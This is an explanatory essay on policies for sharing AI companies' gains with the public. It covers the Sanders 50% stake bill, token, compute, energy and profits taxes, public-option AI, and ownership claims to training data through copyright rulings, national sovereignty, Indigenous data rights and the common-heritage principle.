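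Anthropic's share structure shows how little control an ordinary shareholder may have. Fortune described it in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), after the company filed to sell shares to the public on October 26. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own holding company. They lose this control only if the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

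All other shares together have 49.9% of the vote. If those shares carry equal votes, a public stake of 5% of them would have about 2.5% of the vote, and a stake of half would have about 25%. The founders could always outvote either stake. Similarly, a non-profit foundation legally controls OpenAI while owning 26% of it.

Sanders's rule about classes of share is meant to handle such arrangements, but it does not fit this one well. If the founders' share is a class of its own, the Treasury would apparently be entitled to a second one, and two shares cannot each carry 50.1% of the vote. The Treasury would have to resolve this by regulation. The trust may be harder to deal with, because if its power to choose directors comes from the company's charter instead of from shares, the Treasury could own half of the shares without affecting that power.

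People who want the public to share in AI companies' profits without politicians running the companies may see the weak voting power of a 5% stake as an advantage. The stake would then be a financial asset, and could not be justified as a way for the public to say no to AI companies.

### A British fund in return for public help

A British proposal bases its case less on training data. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company grow. Byrne, a Labour member of Parliament who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, lists the state's contributions to AI in *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (2026): planning permission, grid connections, research funding, computing capacity, government contracts and public datasets.

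Some of these resemble oil more closely than web pages do. By July 2026 another 315 data-centre projects had applied to connect to the British electricity grid, and Microsoft had been offered connection dates as late as 2033. A connection given to one data centre is unavailable to the next in the queue, so an early place is valuable and the state could ask for shares in exchange. A company could refuse these terms, which it could not do under Sanders's levy. But many data centres belong to firms that rent them out, so the public might end up with shares in the landlord and none in the company that makes the model.

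Byrne would build on Sovereign AI, a £500 million state fund that invests in British AI companies and aims to earn a return for taxpayers, according to Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing*. The UK government announced that the fund's first investment was in Callosum, a start-up. Divided among about 69 million residents, the £500 million comes to roughly £7 each. A 5% yearly draw would pay each resident 36 pence, so a British dividend would need a fund many times larger.

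### Investment

An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, makes the main economic objection, that AI, unlike oil, depends on continued innovation by private firms. If the government takes half of the successful companies, investors may put less money into the next ones. The reply is that a levy on existing shares cannot undo the investments that created them. That would be a good answer if the levy happened only once, as Sanders says it would, but it applies again whenever a company issues more shares.

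Suppose a company is worth $1 billion after the levy, with the Treasury and the original owners each holding half. The company then sells shares to raise $100 million for a new model. The new investors insist on shares worth what they paid, and the Treasury receives an equal number of shares for free. If the model turns out to be worth the $100 million it cost, the company is worth $1.1 billion. The Treasury owns $550 million of that and the new investors own $100 million, which leaves the original owners with $450 million. They have lost $50 million on a project that broke even. They recover their original $500 million only if the model is worth $200 million, twice its cost.

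A company could avoid this by borrowing or by reinvesting its income, because the levy applies only to shares. An established chipmaker could do so easily, but a young lab that loses money would find it much harder to borrow. The levy also covers shares that companies give to employees, including awards promised before the law took effect, so for each share given to an engineer, the company would have to give another to the Treasury, further reducing the owners' stake.

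Congress could exempt shares sold for cash at a fair price. The public's stake would then shrink with each sale. If a company with 200 shares sold 20 more, the stake would fall from 50% to about 45%. That dilution seems reasonable in exchange for removing the penalty on new investment.

The threshold would create a separate problem. A start-up with $199 million in receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe a half stake. Owners of a company near the threshold might hold back sales, or sell it to a larger company that had already given up its stake. A stake that rose gradually with receipts would reduce the problem.

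### Moves abroad

Companies might also leave the country. Sanders's bill covers the simplest version, in which an American company puts itself under a new foreign parent. The bill would treat that parent as American if the old shareholders still owned more than half of it, or if managers ran the group mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income were there. It would exempt groups with substantial business in the new home country.

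These rules would not stop founders from starting their next company in London or Toronto, or prevent a foreign takeover that moved both ownership and management abroad. The bill's definition of a covered company includes foreign firms, but the Treasury could hardly make a Chinese developer issue shares to it. Companies would have less reason to leave if the stake were smaller, or if the state offered them something they could not get elsewhere, as in Byrne's deal.

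### Valuation and losses

The Treasury can take half of a company without knowing its value, which it needs only to calculate the 5% draw. For shares that do not trade on a market, the bill lets the Treasury use the latest transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method, updated at least once a year. Suppose the last funding round valued a lab at $800 billion and its real value has since fallen to $400 billion. The public's half would be recorded at $400 billion, so the draw would be $20 billion, or 10% of the stake's real value of $200 billion. This problem would shrink as companies listed their shares, which Anthropic plans to do.

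Losses are harder to avoid. Schena asks what would happen if AI companies proved unprofitable and their shares fell. If the fund dropped by 60%, from $7 trillion to $2.8 trillion, the draw would fall to $140 billion. Families that had come to rely on the payment would see it fall from $1,000 to about $400 a person. The averaging rule covers only one year, so it would not cushion the fall for long. To spread the risk over other industries, the commission would have to sell AI shares and lose the votes that come with them.

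### The proposals after the 2026 midterm elections

About seven in ten Americans said in a June 2026 survey that the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, according to Schena. Byrne cites a May poll in Britain by King's College London in which 65% expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected them to be shared fairly. The British poll measured distrust of the present arrangement, and people who feel that distrust could still prefer ordinary taxes to a public fund.

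Despite its popularity, the Sanders bill has not become law, which Roll Call judged unlikely while Republicans controlled Congress. In August, congressional researchers warned that it could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). An obvious ground would be the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Sanders calls the transfer an excise tax, and a court would have to decide whether it is one. A donation like OpenAI's would avoid that dispute because the owner consents, although Axios expects a deal with the labs would also need an act of Congress. Neither OpenAI nor the White House has announced a deal.

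Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027 (the law firm WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Sanders will have to introduce his bill again, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins, and Trump could still veto it. *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook* (Harder, 2026) reports that the party is gaining power to scrutinise Trump's investments in companies just as his approach is winning support.

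Britain's Chancellor announced a large AI package in October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) summarises its aims as spreading the opportunities of AI, helping British AI firms to grow and protecting the country from threats, and does not include a dividend fund among them.

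## The case for ordinary taxes, or for no charge at all

Many economists would ignore training data and tax AI companies by the same rules as other companies. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that experts with quite different politics favour this neutrality. A special levy would require defining an AI company, which Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) call a "daunting challenge" in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*. If a bank replaces half of its staff with software that runs on an OpenAI model, much of the gain may appear in the bank's profit. A general profits tax would cover that gain, but a levy on OpenAI would not.

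The economist Allison Schrager argues in a Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives that the U.S. government already shares in AI's success without owning a stake in AI companies. It taxes the companies' profits, their workers' pay and their shareholders' gains, and it will collect more from other industries if AI makes them more productive.

This works less well if income moves from wages to profits. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, put labour's share of federal tax revenue at about three-quarters, and Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, at two-thirds. But if the economy grows enough, workers can receive a smaller share of it and still earn the same amount in total. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, cites an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists, in which AI raises national output by 32.4%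 by 2030 while labour's share falls from 60% to 45.2%. Total pay hardly changes in that scenario, although some workers could lose a great deal while others gain.

### Which taxes change what people do

A tax distorts the economy when people or companies change their behaviour to avoid it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, sort taxes by this test. A tax on wages leads some people to work less, and a tax on the normal return to investment leads some to save less. A tax on rent does not change behaviour, for the same reason that the oil company in the earlier example keeps pumping. Korinek and Lockwood list monopoly profits, land, radio spectrum and "unique datasets that cannot be replicated" among the possible sources of rent in an AI economy. A platform's private store of posts fits that last description better than the open web, which any developer can copy.

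If AI takes over much of paid work, they would rely mainly on taxing consumption. Suppose the government adds 25% to the price of everything, so that $125 buys $100 of goods. That has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages together with a single 20% tax on the wealth people already have. It takes the same fraction whether someone spends now or in ten years, so it gives no reason to save less. A yearly tax on investment returns, by contrast, takes more from the person who waits. (Korinek was an unpaid adviser to Anthropic when he wrote this, and Tabarrok now counts him among the company's economists.)

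### A tax on tokens

The main objection to token taxes comes from the production efficiency result, which the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. If a government can tax finished goods freely, it should raise its money from them and not tax what businesses buy from one another. A tax on an input pushes businesses towards costlier methods, so the economy produces less from the same resources.

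Suppose an insurer handles a million claims a year and competition forces it to charge what they cost. A clerk can process a claim for $1.00. An AI model can do it with 80 cents of tokens and 15 cents of a clerk's time for checking, so the insurer uses the model and charges 95 cents. The government then taxes tokens at 10%, the rate Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would pay, according to Osmonbekov. The AI method now costs $1.03, so the insurer goes back to clerks. Customers pay 5 cents more per claim and the government collects nothing. If the government had instead charged 5 cents on each finished claim, customers would have paid the same $1.00, but the insurer would have kept the cheaper method and the government would have collected $50,000.

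When AI is far cheaper than the alternative, the insurer keeps using it and passes the tax on. The tax can then pile up along a chain of companies. If a developer sells $100 of tokens to a software company, a 10% tax adds $10. The software company turns the tokens into a service worth $200 and has to charge $210. Taxing that sale too adds another $21, so the buyer bears $31 of tax. A company that did both steps itself would owe only $20, which favors large firms and encourages small ones to merge. The House token-tax bill charges 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue from AI services, whichever is more, and raises both rates as unemployment rises. Its revenue tax could pile up in the same way unless companies got credit for tax already paid.

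Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business use. According to TaxProf Blog, Lockwood thinks the government could tax someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign. The same subscription can be used for both, so officials would need a system like value-added tax, in which businesses reclaim the tax on their purchases. The economist Brian Albrecht points out in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that a tax with this exemption amounts to an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services. Raghavan and Schneier's fee does not exempt business use.

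The insurance example leaves out the clerks, who would receive 85 cents in pay for an extra 5 cents per claim. Diamond and Mirrlees assume the government has better ways to help them. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in work that Korinek and Lockwood summarise, find that when redistribution is costly it can be worth discouraging technology that replaces workers, even at some loss of output. Their argument weakens as AI gets cheaper, because an ever larger tax would be needed to make clerks competitive. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for the early years. In its model, AI raises manual wages relative to office wages, so the government should subsidise AI at first and tax it only once office workers would consider moving to manual jobs.

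Supporters of the House bill also argue that the tax code already favors automation. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, presents the tax as a way to help cancel the break that companies get when they automate a job. Dynan and colleagues cite research that finds such a bias, but the government could also correct it by abolishing payroll taxes, which would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%. In the example, the clerk would then cost about 85 cents and the AI method 93 cents, so the insurer would choose the clerk without any tax on tokens. However, payroll taxes pay for Social Security and Medicare.

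### Computing power, electricity, profits and capital gains

| Tax | What the government charges | What it discourages | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that a model generates | Use of AI, including by businesses | Telling business use from private use |
| Computing power | Chips, or time on them | Building data centres and training models | Base shrinks as training becomes more efficient |
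| Data-centre energy | Kilowatt-hours | Electricity use, for AI or anything else | Data centres abroad |
| Excess profits | Profit above the normal return | Little, if officials measure it well | Telling rent from luck |
| Capital gains | Rise in the value of shares, on sale | Saving, and selling shares | Owners who never sell |

Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing power to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an article for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel add that any special AI tax has two conflicting aims, to slow AI and to raise money. If it slows AI a lot, there is little left to tax.

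Energy use is easier to measure, since every data centre has an electricity meter. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at sites above 1 megawatt. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million. If American data centres used 300 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the tax would raise $3 billion, or about $9 per resident. The bill divides the money equally among conservation, housing, toxic-waste clean-up, highways and energy technology, so residents would receive no dividend. It would also charge a video service or a bank's computer centre at the same rate as an AI lab.

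The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) sets out Senator Ron Wyden's plan for a low single-digit percentage tax on data centres' gross receipts. A company that runs its own models in its own data centre makes no sale that officials could tax, so for the largest companies the plan would calculate a minimum tax from the data centre's costs plus a profit margin. With yearly costs of $10 billion, a 10% margin and a 3% tax, a company would owe at least $330 million, even in a year when it lost money.

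Wyden would also stop companies from deducting the full cost of new data-centre equipment in the first year. By Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning this is a step in the wrong direction, because a profits tax falls only on rent when companies can deduct investment immediately and cannot deduct interest. American companies can often deduct both, which can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy. Ending the interest deduction would remove the subsidy without penalising investment.

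An excess-profits tax should distort least, but luck is easy to mistake for rent. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten AI labs. Nine fail and the tenth earns $110 billion. That lab seems to have made $100 billion of excess profit, but the investors as a group have earned only 10% on their $100 billion. A 50% tax on the winner's profit would leave them $40 billion short of what they put in, and fewer people would fund the next ten labs. If the government also refunded half of the failed labs' losses, as in the Brown tax, it would collect a net $5 billion and the investors would still earn 10% on the half of their money still at risk. An excess-profits tax may also raise little at first. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), early rents are too small for a profits tax to compensate the workers AI replaces, so the government also has to tax the workers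 AI helps.

Gordon and Patel would rather tax all capital income more heavily, and Dynan and colleagues' estimates show how lightly the United States taxes it now. New investments that earn just the normal return pay about 10%. Existing assets and excess profits pay 28%, combining the 21% corporate tax with an effective 9% on shareholders' gains. Assuming AI's capital income is split evenly between the two kinds, and allowing for evasion, Dynan and colleagues estimate a tax rate of 15%, compared with an average of 25.9% for the richest fifth of households. In their most disruptive scenario, where AI removes many jobs and all the gains go to owners of capital, federal debt after 30 years is below the official projection by 49% of national output. At a tax rate of 25.9%, the difference would be 94%.

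The 9% is so low because owners pay only when they sell, and their heirs never pay on gains made before the owner's death. A founder whose shares rise from nothing to $1 billion, and who never sells, owes no capital gains tax. If her children sell the shares as soon as they inherit them, they owe none either. Congress could end this rule without defining AI. But higher taxes on capital reduce saving and investment and encourage owners to move money abroad.

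### Energy taxes and publicly built AI

Schneier, who proposed the per-word fee with Raghavan in 2023, has since favoured a tax on energy. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's goals but object that a government with shares in AI companies would want those shares to rise. If part of the fund would double in value when Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, they argue, its managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Nathan Sanders and Schneier would instead use a tax to share the money and a separate institution to influence the technology.

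*Warren for TIME* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, calls for a levy on the energy that data centres use. Nathan Sanders and Schneier think a token tax would have much the same effect. However, more efficient chips would reduce what a company owes under an energy tax but not under a token tax. The justification has also changed. In 2023 Schneier wanted companies to pay for the public's writing, while the energy tax is meant to pay for the social disruption that AI causes.

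Their institution is an "AI Public Option", a model that public bodies build and run, so that private companies have to match it or lose customers. Switzerland has a small version called Apertus, which public researchers trained on appropriately licensed data, using public supercomputers that run on renewable energy. Nathan Sanders and Schneier concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but they rate it far above them for transparency and respect for copyright. Such a model puts pressure on private companies only if customers would switch to it. That may be hard to achieve, because the largest cloud companies are spending roughly $700 billion on data centres this year, according to Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff. A public lab with a much smaller budget might do better in fields that companies neglect, such as small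 languages. People would then get a useful service in return for public data, without anyone having to calculate what their data was worth.

### Profits that the tax office never sees

As supporters of royalties and public stakes point out, a profits tax collects nothing from a company that spends all its income on new chips or models. A profitable company can also move its profit abroad. Suppose an American lab earns $10 billion and pays $9 billion of it in fees for the use of its model, which legally belongs to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Its U.S. tax at 21% falls from $2.1 billion to $210 million. Officials can dispute the fee, but a fair fee is hard to prove when no other company sells the same model.

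The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) would have the government take non-voting shares instead of the tax. Dynan and colleagues note that companies avoid tax to have more money for their shareholders, so a government that held shares would gain from the avoidance too. According to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*, the legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz also prefer a one-time tax paid in shares to a higher income tax, partly because it reaches foreign investors and companies with unusual structures.

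Defenders of ordinary taxes can reply that a company with no profit today has mostly postponed its taxes, and that if its investments never pay off, there was no rent to share. A consumption tax is charged where the customer is, so a company can't avoid it by moving its model to another country. This reply fails only if AI companies reinvest for decades and neither profits nor consumption ever catch up.

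Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case, in which AI systems own the capital themselves and spend what they don't reinvest on their own goals. They would then tax the capital directly, as a forester harvests part of a growing forest. In their simplest model the best yearly rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. With β at 0.96, the rate is 4%. This rate doesn't depend on how fast the capital grows. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, so extra money matters less to them then, and in this model the two effects cancel.

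### Free use

Opponents of any charge point out that copying a web page takes nothing from anyone. A toll on a half-empty bridge keeps some drivers away but barely reduces wear on the bridge. A fee on public text would likewise stop some people from building useful things with it, without leaving any more text for others. A student who learns to program from free tutorials owes their writers nothing when she gets a job, and on this view an AI developer owes nothing either, unless the courts decide that training needs permission.

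The public also already gets something in return. At GPT-6 Luna's price, a 1,000-word letter costs less than a tenth of a cent. Someone who would have paid $20 for help with it keeps almost all of that money, a gain that appears in no company's accounts. Companies would pass on a large fee, which would reduce this gain. The American Action Forum, a think tank, similarly argues in *An End to AI Competition?* that public stakes would give the government perverse incentives at consumers' expense. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects that supporters of such a tax rely on "oversimplified and overconfident predictions" about decades of technological change.

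Charges can also protect the large companies they are aimed at from smaller competitors. If the records, audits and lawyers for a data royalty cost $2 million a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend 20%. Schrager expects public stakes to do similar harm, because investors and regulators would favour the companies the government had a stake in.

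Some of these objections are about design, and lawmakers can address them by, for instance, exempting small companies. Fees do reach customers, but so do the consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend, and a dividend could return the money. People do gain from cheap AI, but in proportion to how much they use it, and a translator who has lost her clients may gain very little. The gain also depends on competition. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, once the government redistributes some of the gains, all workers are better off with competing AI companies than with a monopoly.

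The harder objection is that people have to keep writing new web pages, whereas the bridge already exists. If Chan and colleagues are right that chatbots draw readers away from the sites they were trained on, free use of existing pages could lead people to write fewer new ones. A government could keep the text free and pay for new writing out of general taxation, as it already pays for libraries and research. All taxpayers would bear the cost, including those who never use AI, and officials would have to choose which writers to support.

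## Who could claim the data: creators, nations or everyone

An oil state can charge for its oil because its law makes it the owner, whether or not it helped to make the oil. Anyone who wants to charge for public data in the same way needs a comparable claim to ownership. The people who made the material, their countries, their communities and humanity as a whole all have a case for owning it.

### Title to oil

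In most countries the state owns underground resources, so a farmer who finds oil under a field cannot sell it. In much of the United States, the farmer owns the oil and can sell the mineral rights while keeping the farm, in which case the buyer collects the royalty.

International law also recognises a people's claim to the resources of its own territory. In 1952 Chile proposed, in United Nations human rights talks, that the right of self-determination should include permanent sovereignty over natural wealth. The General Assembly adopted the principle ten years later in resolution 1803, by 87 votes to 2 with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*. The resolution covers foreign investment, expropriation and the sharing of profits. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803* (1962) gives the right to "peoples and nations", who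 must use it for national development and the well-being of the people. The resolution is not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has since treated the principle as customary law, which binds states generally.

A law that gives oil to the state takes nothing from a maker, because nobody made the oil. But people made the public data, and copyright law already gives many of them ownership rights in it.

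### Copyright and data as labour

A writer owns the copyright in a text from the moment of writing it, and in many countries the right lasts until 70 years after the writer's death. Copyright protects the wording but not the facts, ideas or style, and it does not cover a star rating or a record of clicks.

Copyright often belongs to someone other than the writer. A newspaper usually owns its staff's articles, and a novelist may have signed rights over to a publisher. People who post on a social network normally keep their copyright but give the platform a broad licence. If copyright owners win the right to charge, a good part of the money will go to companies. Wikipedia's contributors would have little to sell, because their open licence already allows commercial reuse.

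A state could claim title to works in the public domain without displacing an owner, because nobody owns them. Argentina did something similar in 1958, when it began charging for commercial use of works whose copyright had expired and put the money into an arts fund. But most public-domain material is old, so it would be a weak basis for charging a company whose customers want help with current software.

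*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Arrieta-Ibarra, Weyl and three co-authors, offers creators a claim that does not depend on copyright. It argues that data should be treated as work, whereas technology companies treat it as capital, a by-product that users leave behind in return for free services. Because a few platforms buy most of the data, they can hold its price down to nothing, much as the only employer in a small town can hold down wages. Users could form unions that bargain for them and withhold data if talks fail. Paying users would also improve the data, because they would have a reason to label a photograph or correct a translation carefully.

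This argument applies better to people who rate a chatbot's answers than to people who wrote the pages on the open web. Pay can encourage new work but cannot change a blog post written in 2012. A union can stop its members from contributing more, but the developer keeps its copies of what they have already published.

Wages would also divide the money differently from a dividend. Suppose developers pay $1 billion for 10 trillion words, or a hundredth of a cent per word. A novelist who has published a million words would receive $100, and someone who has written 5,000 words of restaurant reviews would receive 50 cents. Arrieta-Ibarra and her co-authors would see this link to contribution as a strength. They contrast a future of paid data work with one in which people who have lost their jobs live on a universal basic income.

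### Fair use in the American courts

Whether copyright owners in the United States can charge for AI training depends on fair use. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A use is transformative if it gives the material a new purpose or character, which makes a finding of fair use more likely.

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. One of them, William Alsup, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that using books to train Claude was "exceedingly transformative" and fair, according to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). Anthropic could also scan printed books it had bought, but it could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. The company later settled the piracy claims. On this reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of a $20 novel owes the author nothing more for training on it,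 and lawful access to an open web page is usually free.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but mainly because the authors had produced too little evidence of lost sales. He thought AI could flood the market with competing books, and that training without permission would often be illegal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out that both decisions rested on the evidence before each judge. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training might be fair use and some might not.

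The most important ruling since then came on September 29, 2026, from the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. To teach the program which passages answer a legal question, its contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. A lower court had found that ROSS infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

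Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the appeals court that Westlaw's headnotes, which summarize judicial opinions, were creative enough for copyright. She also wrote that ROSS's use of them was not fair, because ROSS wanted to use them for a very similar purpose, in direct competition with Westlaw. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court found the use "minimally transformative at best". Judicial opinions have no copyright, and ROSS could search about ten million of them freely. A single legal database can therefore contain both uncopyrighted text and summaries owned by a company.

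The court left the main question about chatbots open. ROSS's program only returned passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing new, and Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Copyright lawyers expect to test almost immediately how far the reasoning reaches, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, shares the view of the rights holders' group that published the article. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice. The reasoning would apply most easily to a chatbot that summarises the news for people who would otherwise read the newspaper, and much less easily to a model that learned from novels and now writes computer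 code. The decision binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the U.S. Virgin Islands.

In the next large case, Judge Sidney Stein in New York is handling the combined suits of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties asked him in September to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The companies argue that their models learn from the works instead of reproducing them. The publishers argue that unlicensed copying has produced rivals to their own products. Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief for the publishers, the American Library Association backed the companies, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

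### Taxing without owning

Neither outcome of the copyright litigation in New York would make the public an owner of the data. If training infringes copyright, the companies will owe money to the publishers and authors, who can also refuse permission. If training is fair use, nobody can charge for it under copyright, and the government has no better claim than *The New York Times*. Congress could pass a law that required payment and sent some of the money to the public, but this would be a new charge rather than a debt the companies already owed.

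A government can tax what it does not own, as it does with cigarettes, but it lacks an owner's other powers. Norway can refuse to license an oil field or choose the company that offers the best terms, but a government that does not own web pages cannot stop a developer from copying those that anyone may lawfully copy. An owner can also charge every buyer, wherever the buyer sells the resulting product, while a tax reaches only companies with some connection to the country. A Chinese developer that trained on American web pages and sold its model only in Brazil would owe the United States no tax.

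A tax requires no proof of who made the data, but its supporters could not justify it as payment for what the companies took. They would have to defend it against the alternatives, including the consumption and capital taxes that economists prefer.

### Sovereign data

Some governments claim authority over data because it is produced or stored in their territory. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, trace one version of this claim to a 2010 Chinese government paper, which asserted a country's sovereignty over the internet within its borders. They compare today's arguments with the struggle over oil in the Middle East, where contracts called concessions once gave foreign companies exclusive rights over large areas of land.

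The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, paid Iran royalties calculated with mathematical formulas. Yew and colleagues cite historical research that found these formulas let the company compromise over money while keeping control of the oil. New contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal ownership, but a country that could not examine a company's operations still had little real authority. A data royalty could fail in the same way, because officials would depend on the companies' own training records.

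The comparison with oil has limits, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies came to buy a host country's oil, while AI companies come to sell governments "sovereign" data centres and models, which can obscure what the companies receive in return, such as land, electricity and data. Many governments also want control more than money. For example, South Korean interest in a national model grew after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands, which South Korea holds, as disputed.

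A country can stop an oil tanker from leaving port, but it has no similar control over web pages that developers abroad copied years ago. Languages also cross borders, so if France claimed a royalty on text in French, it would be charging for the work of people in Senegal, Belgium and Quebec. A country has a much stronger claim to records that the state can withhold, such as hospital files, but those are not public data.

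### Communities and Indigenous peoples

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom to distinguish two kinds of shared resource. Under open access, anyone may take what they like. In a governed commons, such as an Alpine pasture, a defined group sets the rules, watches for breaches and punishes them. Even a collection of text needs upkeep, because checking, hosting and documenting it takes labour and money. Wikipedia's editors, for example, therefore have a reasonable claim to receive help with this work, even though they have given up the right to a royalty.

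Most people who write on the web have no group to represent them. Nobody keeps a list of the people who wrote product reviews and forum posts, so nobody can sign a contract for them. A government could create a trust to act for them, but the trust's authority would come from the law rather than from the writers.

Indigenous peoples have some of the clearest collective claims. First Nations in Canada have asserted rights over their data since 1998, and their OCAP principles cover ownership, control, access and possession. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) set out a similar claim for Indigenous peoples more widely. Copyright serves these claims badly because a traditional story may be centuries old and have no known author, which would often leave it free for anyone to use.

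Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days in 2018 and used it to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It has declined to hand the recordings to outside technology companies, which it could do because it had the only copies. A cash dividend would not satisfy a community that wants the right to refuse use of its data, and a compulsory licence like the one in Raghavan and Schneier's plan would take that right away.

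### The common heritage of humanity

Training data comes from people in almost every country, so humanity as a whole may be its most natural owner. International law already has a model for this in the minerals of the deep seabed. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that nations should share them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) made the minerals beyond national limits the "common heritage of mankind", which no state may claim. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls mining on humanity's behalf and must share the proceeds fairly, with particular regard to developing countries. Under the convention's basic scheme, a company that applies for a site must propose an area that can support two mines, and the Authority reserves one of them for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise.

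A treaty on data would have to override or buy out millions of copyright owners, a problem the seabed treaty did not face because nobody owned the minerals before it. Such a system can also move slowly. The International Seabed Authority opened in 1994, but by 2025 its members had still not agreed on rules for commercial mining, so there were no mining royalties to share. The United States never ratified the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed permits under American law. A data authority would need the cooperation of the United States and China, which would be giving the rest of the world a claim on some of their most valuable companies.

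The sums per person would also be small. If the Sanders fund paid out $350 billion a year, an equal split among the world's 8.3 billion people would give each person about $42, compared with $1,000 each if only Americans shared it. For someone living on $3 a day, though, $42 is two weeks' income.

### A French writer and an American dividend

Alaska pays dividends from its own oil only to Alaskans, whereas the American proposals would pay only Americans for data from around the world. If Americans wrote 40% of the text used to train the models, and the $350 billion were a payment for text, Americans would be due $140 billion, or about $410 each, and people abroad would be due the other $210 billion.

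Suppose a novelist in Lyon publishes stories on her own website, and an American company copies them in Virginia and trains a model on them. Under the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty, she can sue in the United States as an American author could, without registering her stories first. But unless she registered them promptly, she cannot claim the fixed damages in American law, which start at $750 a work, and would have to prove her loss or the company's profit from her stories. She receives nothing if the court finds that the copying was fair use.

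European law gives a writer a little more control over her work. She can reserve her rights in a form that crawlers can read, and a company that sells a general-purpose model in the European Union must have a policy for respecting those reservations, no matter where it trains the model. This may keep her future stories out of a model, but it does not pay her for stories already used in training.

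If Congress adopted Raghavan and Schneier's fee, an American who has never written anything online would receive a couple of hundred dollars a year, and the novelist would receive nothing. If the fee covered foreign customers and she had the model write 100,000 words of drafts and translations, the company would probably pass the $100 charge on to her, so she would be paying Americans to use a model that her own work helped to train.

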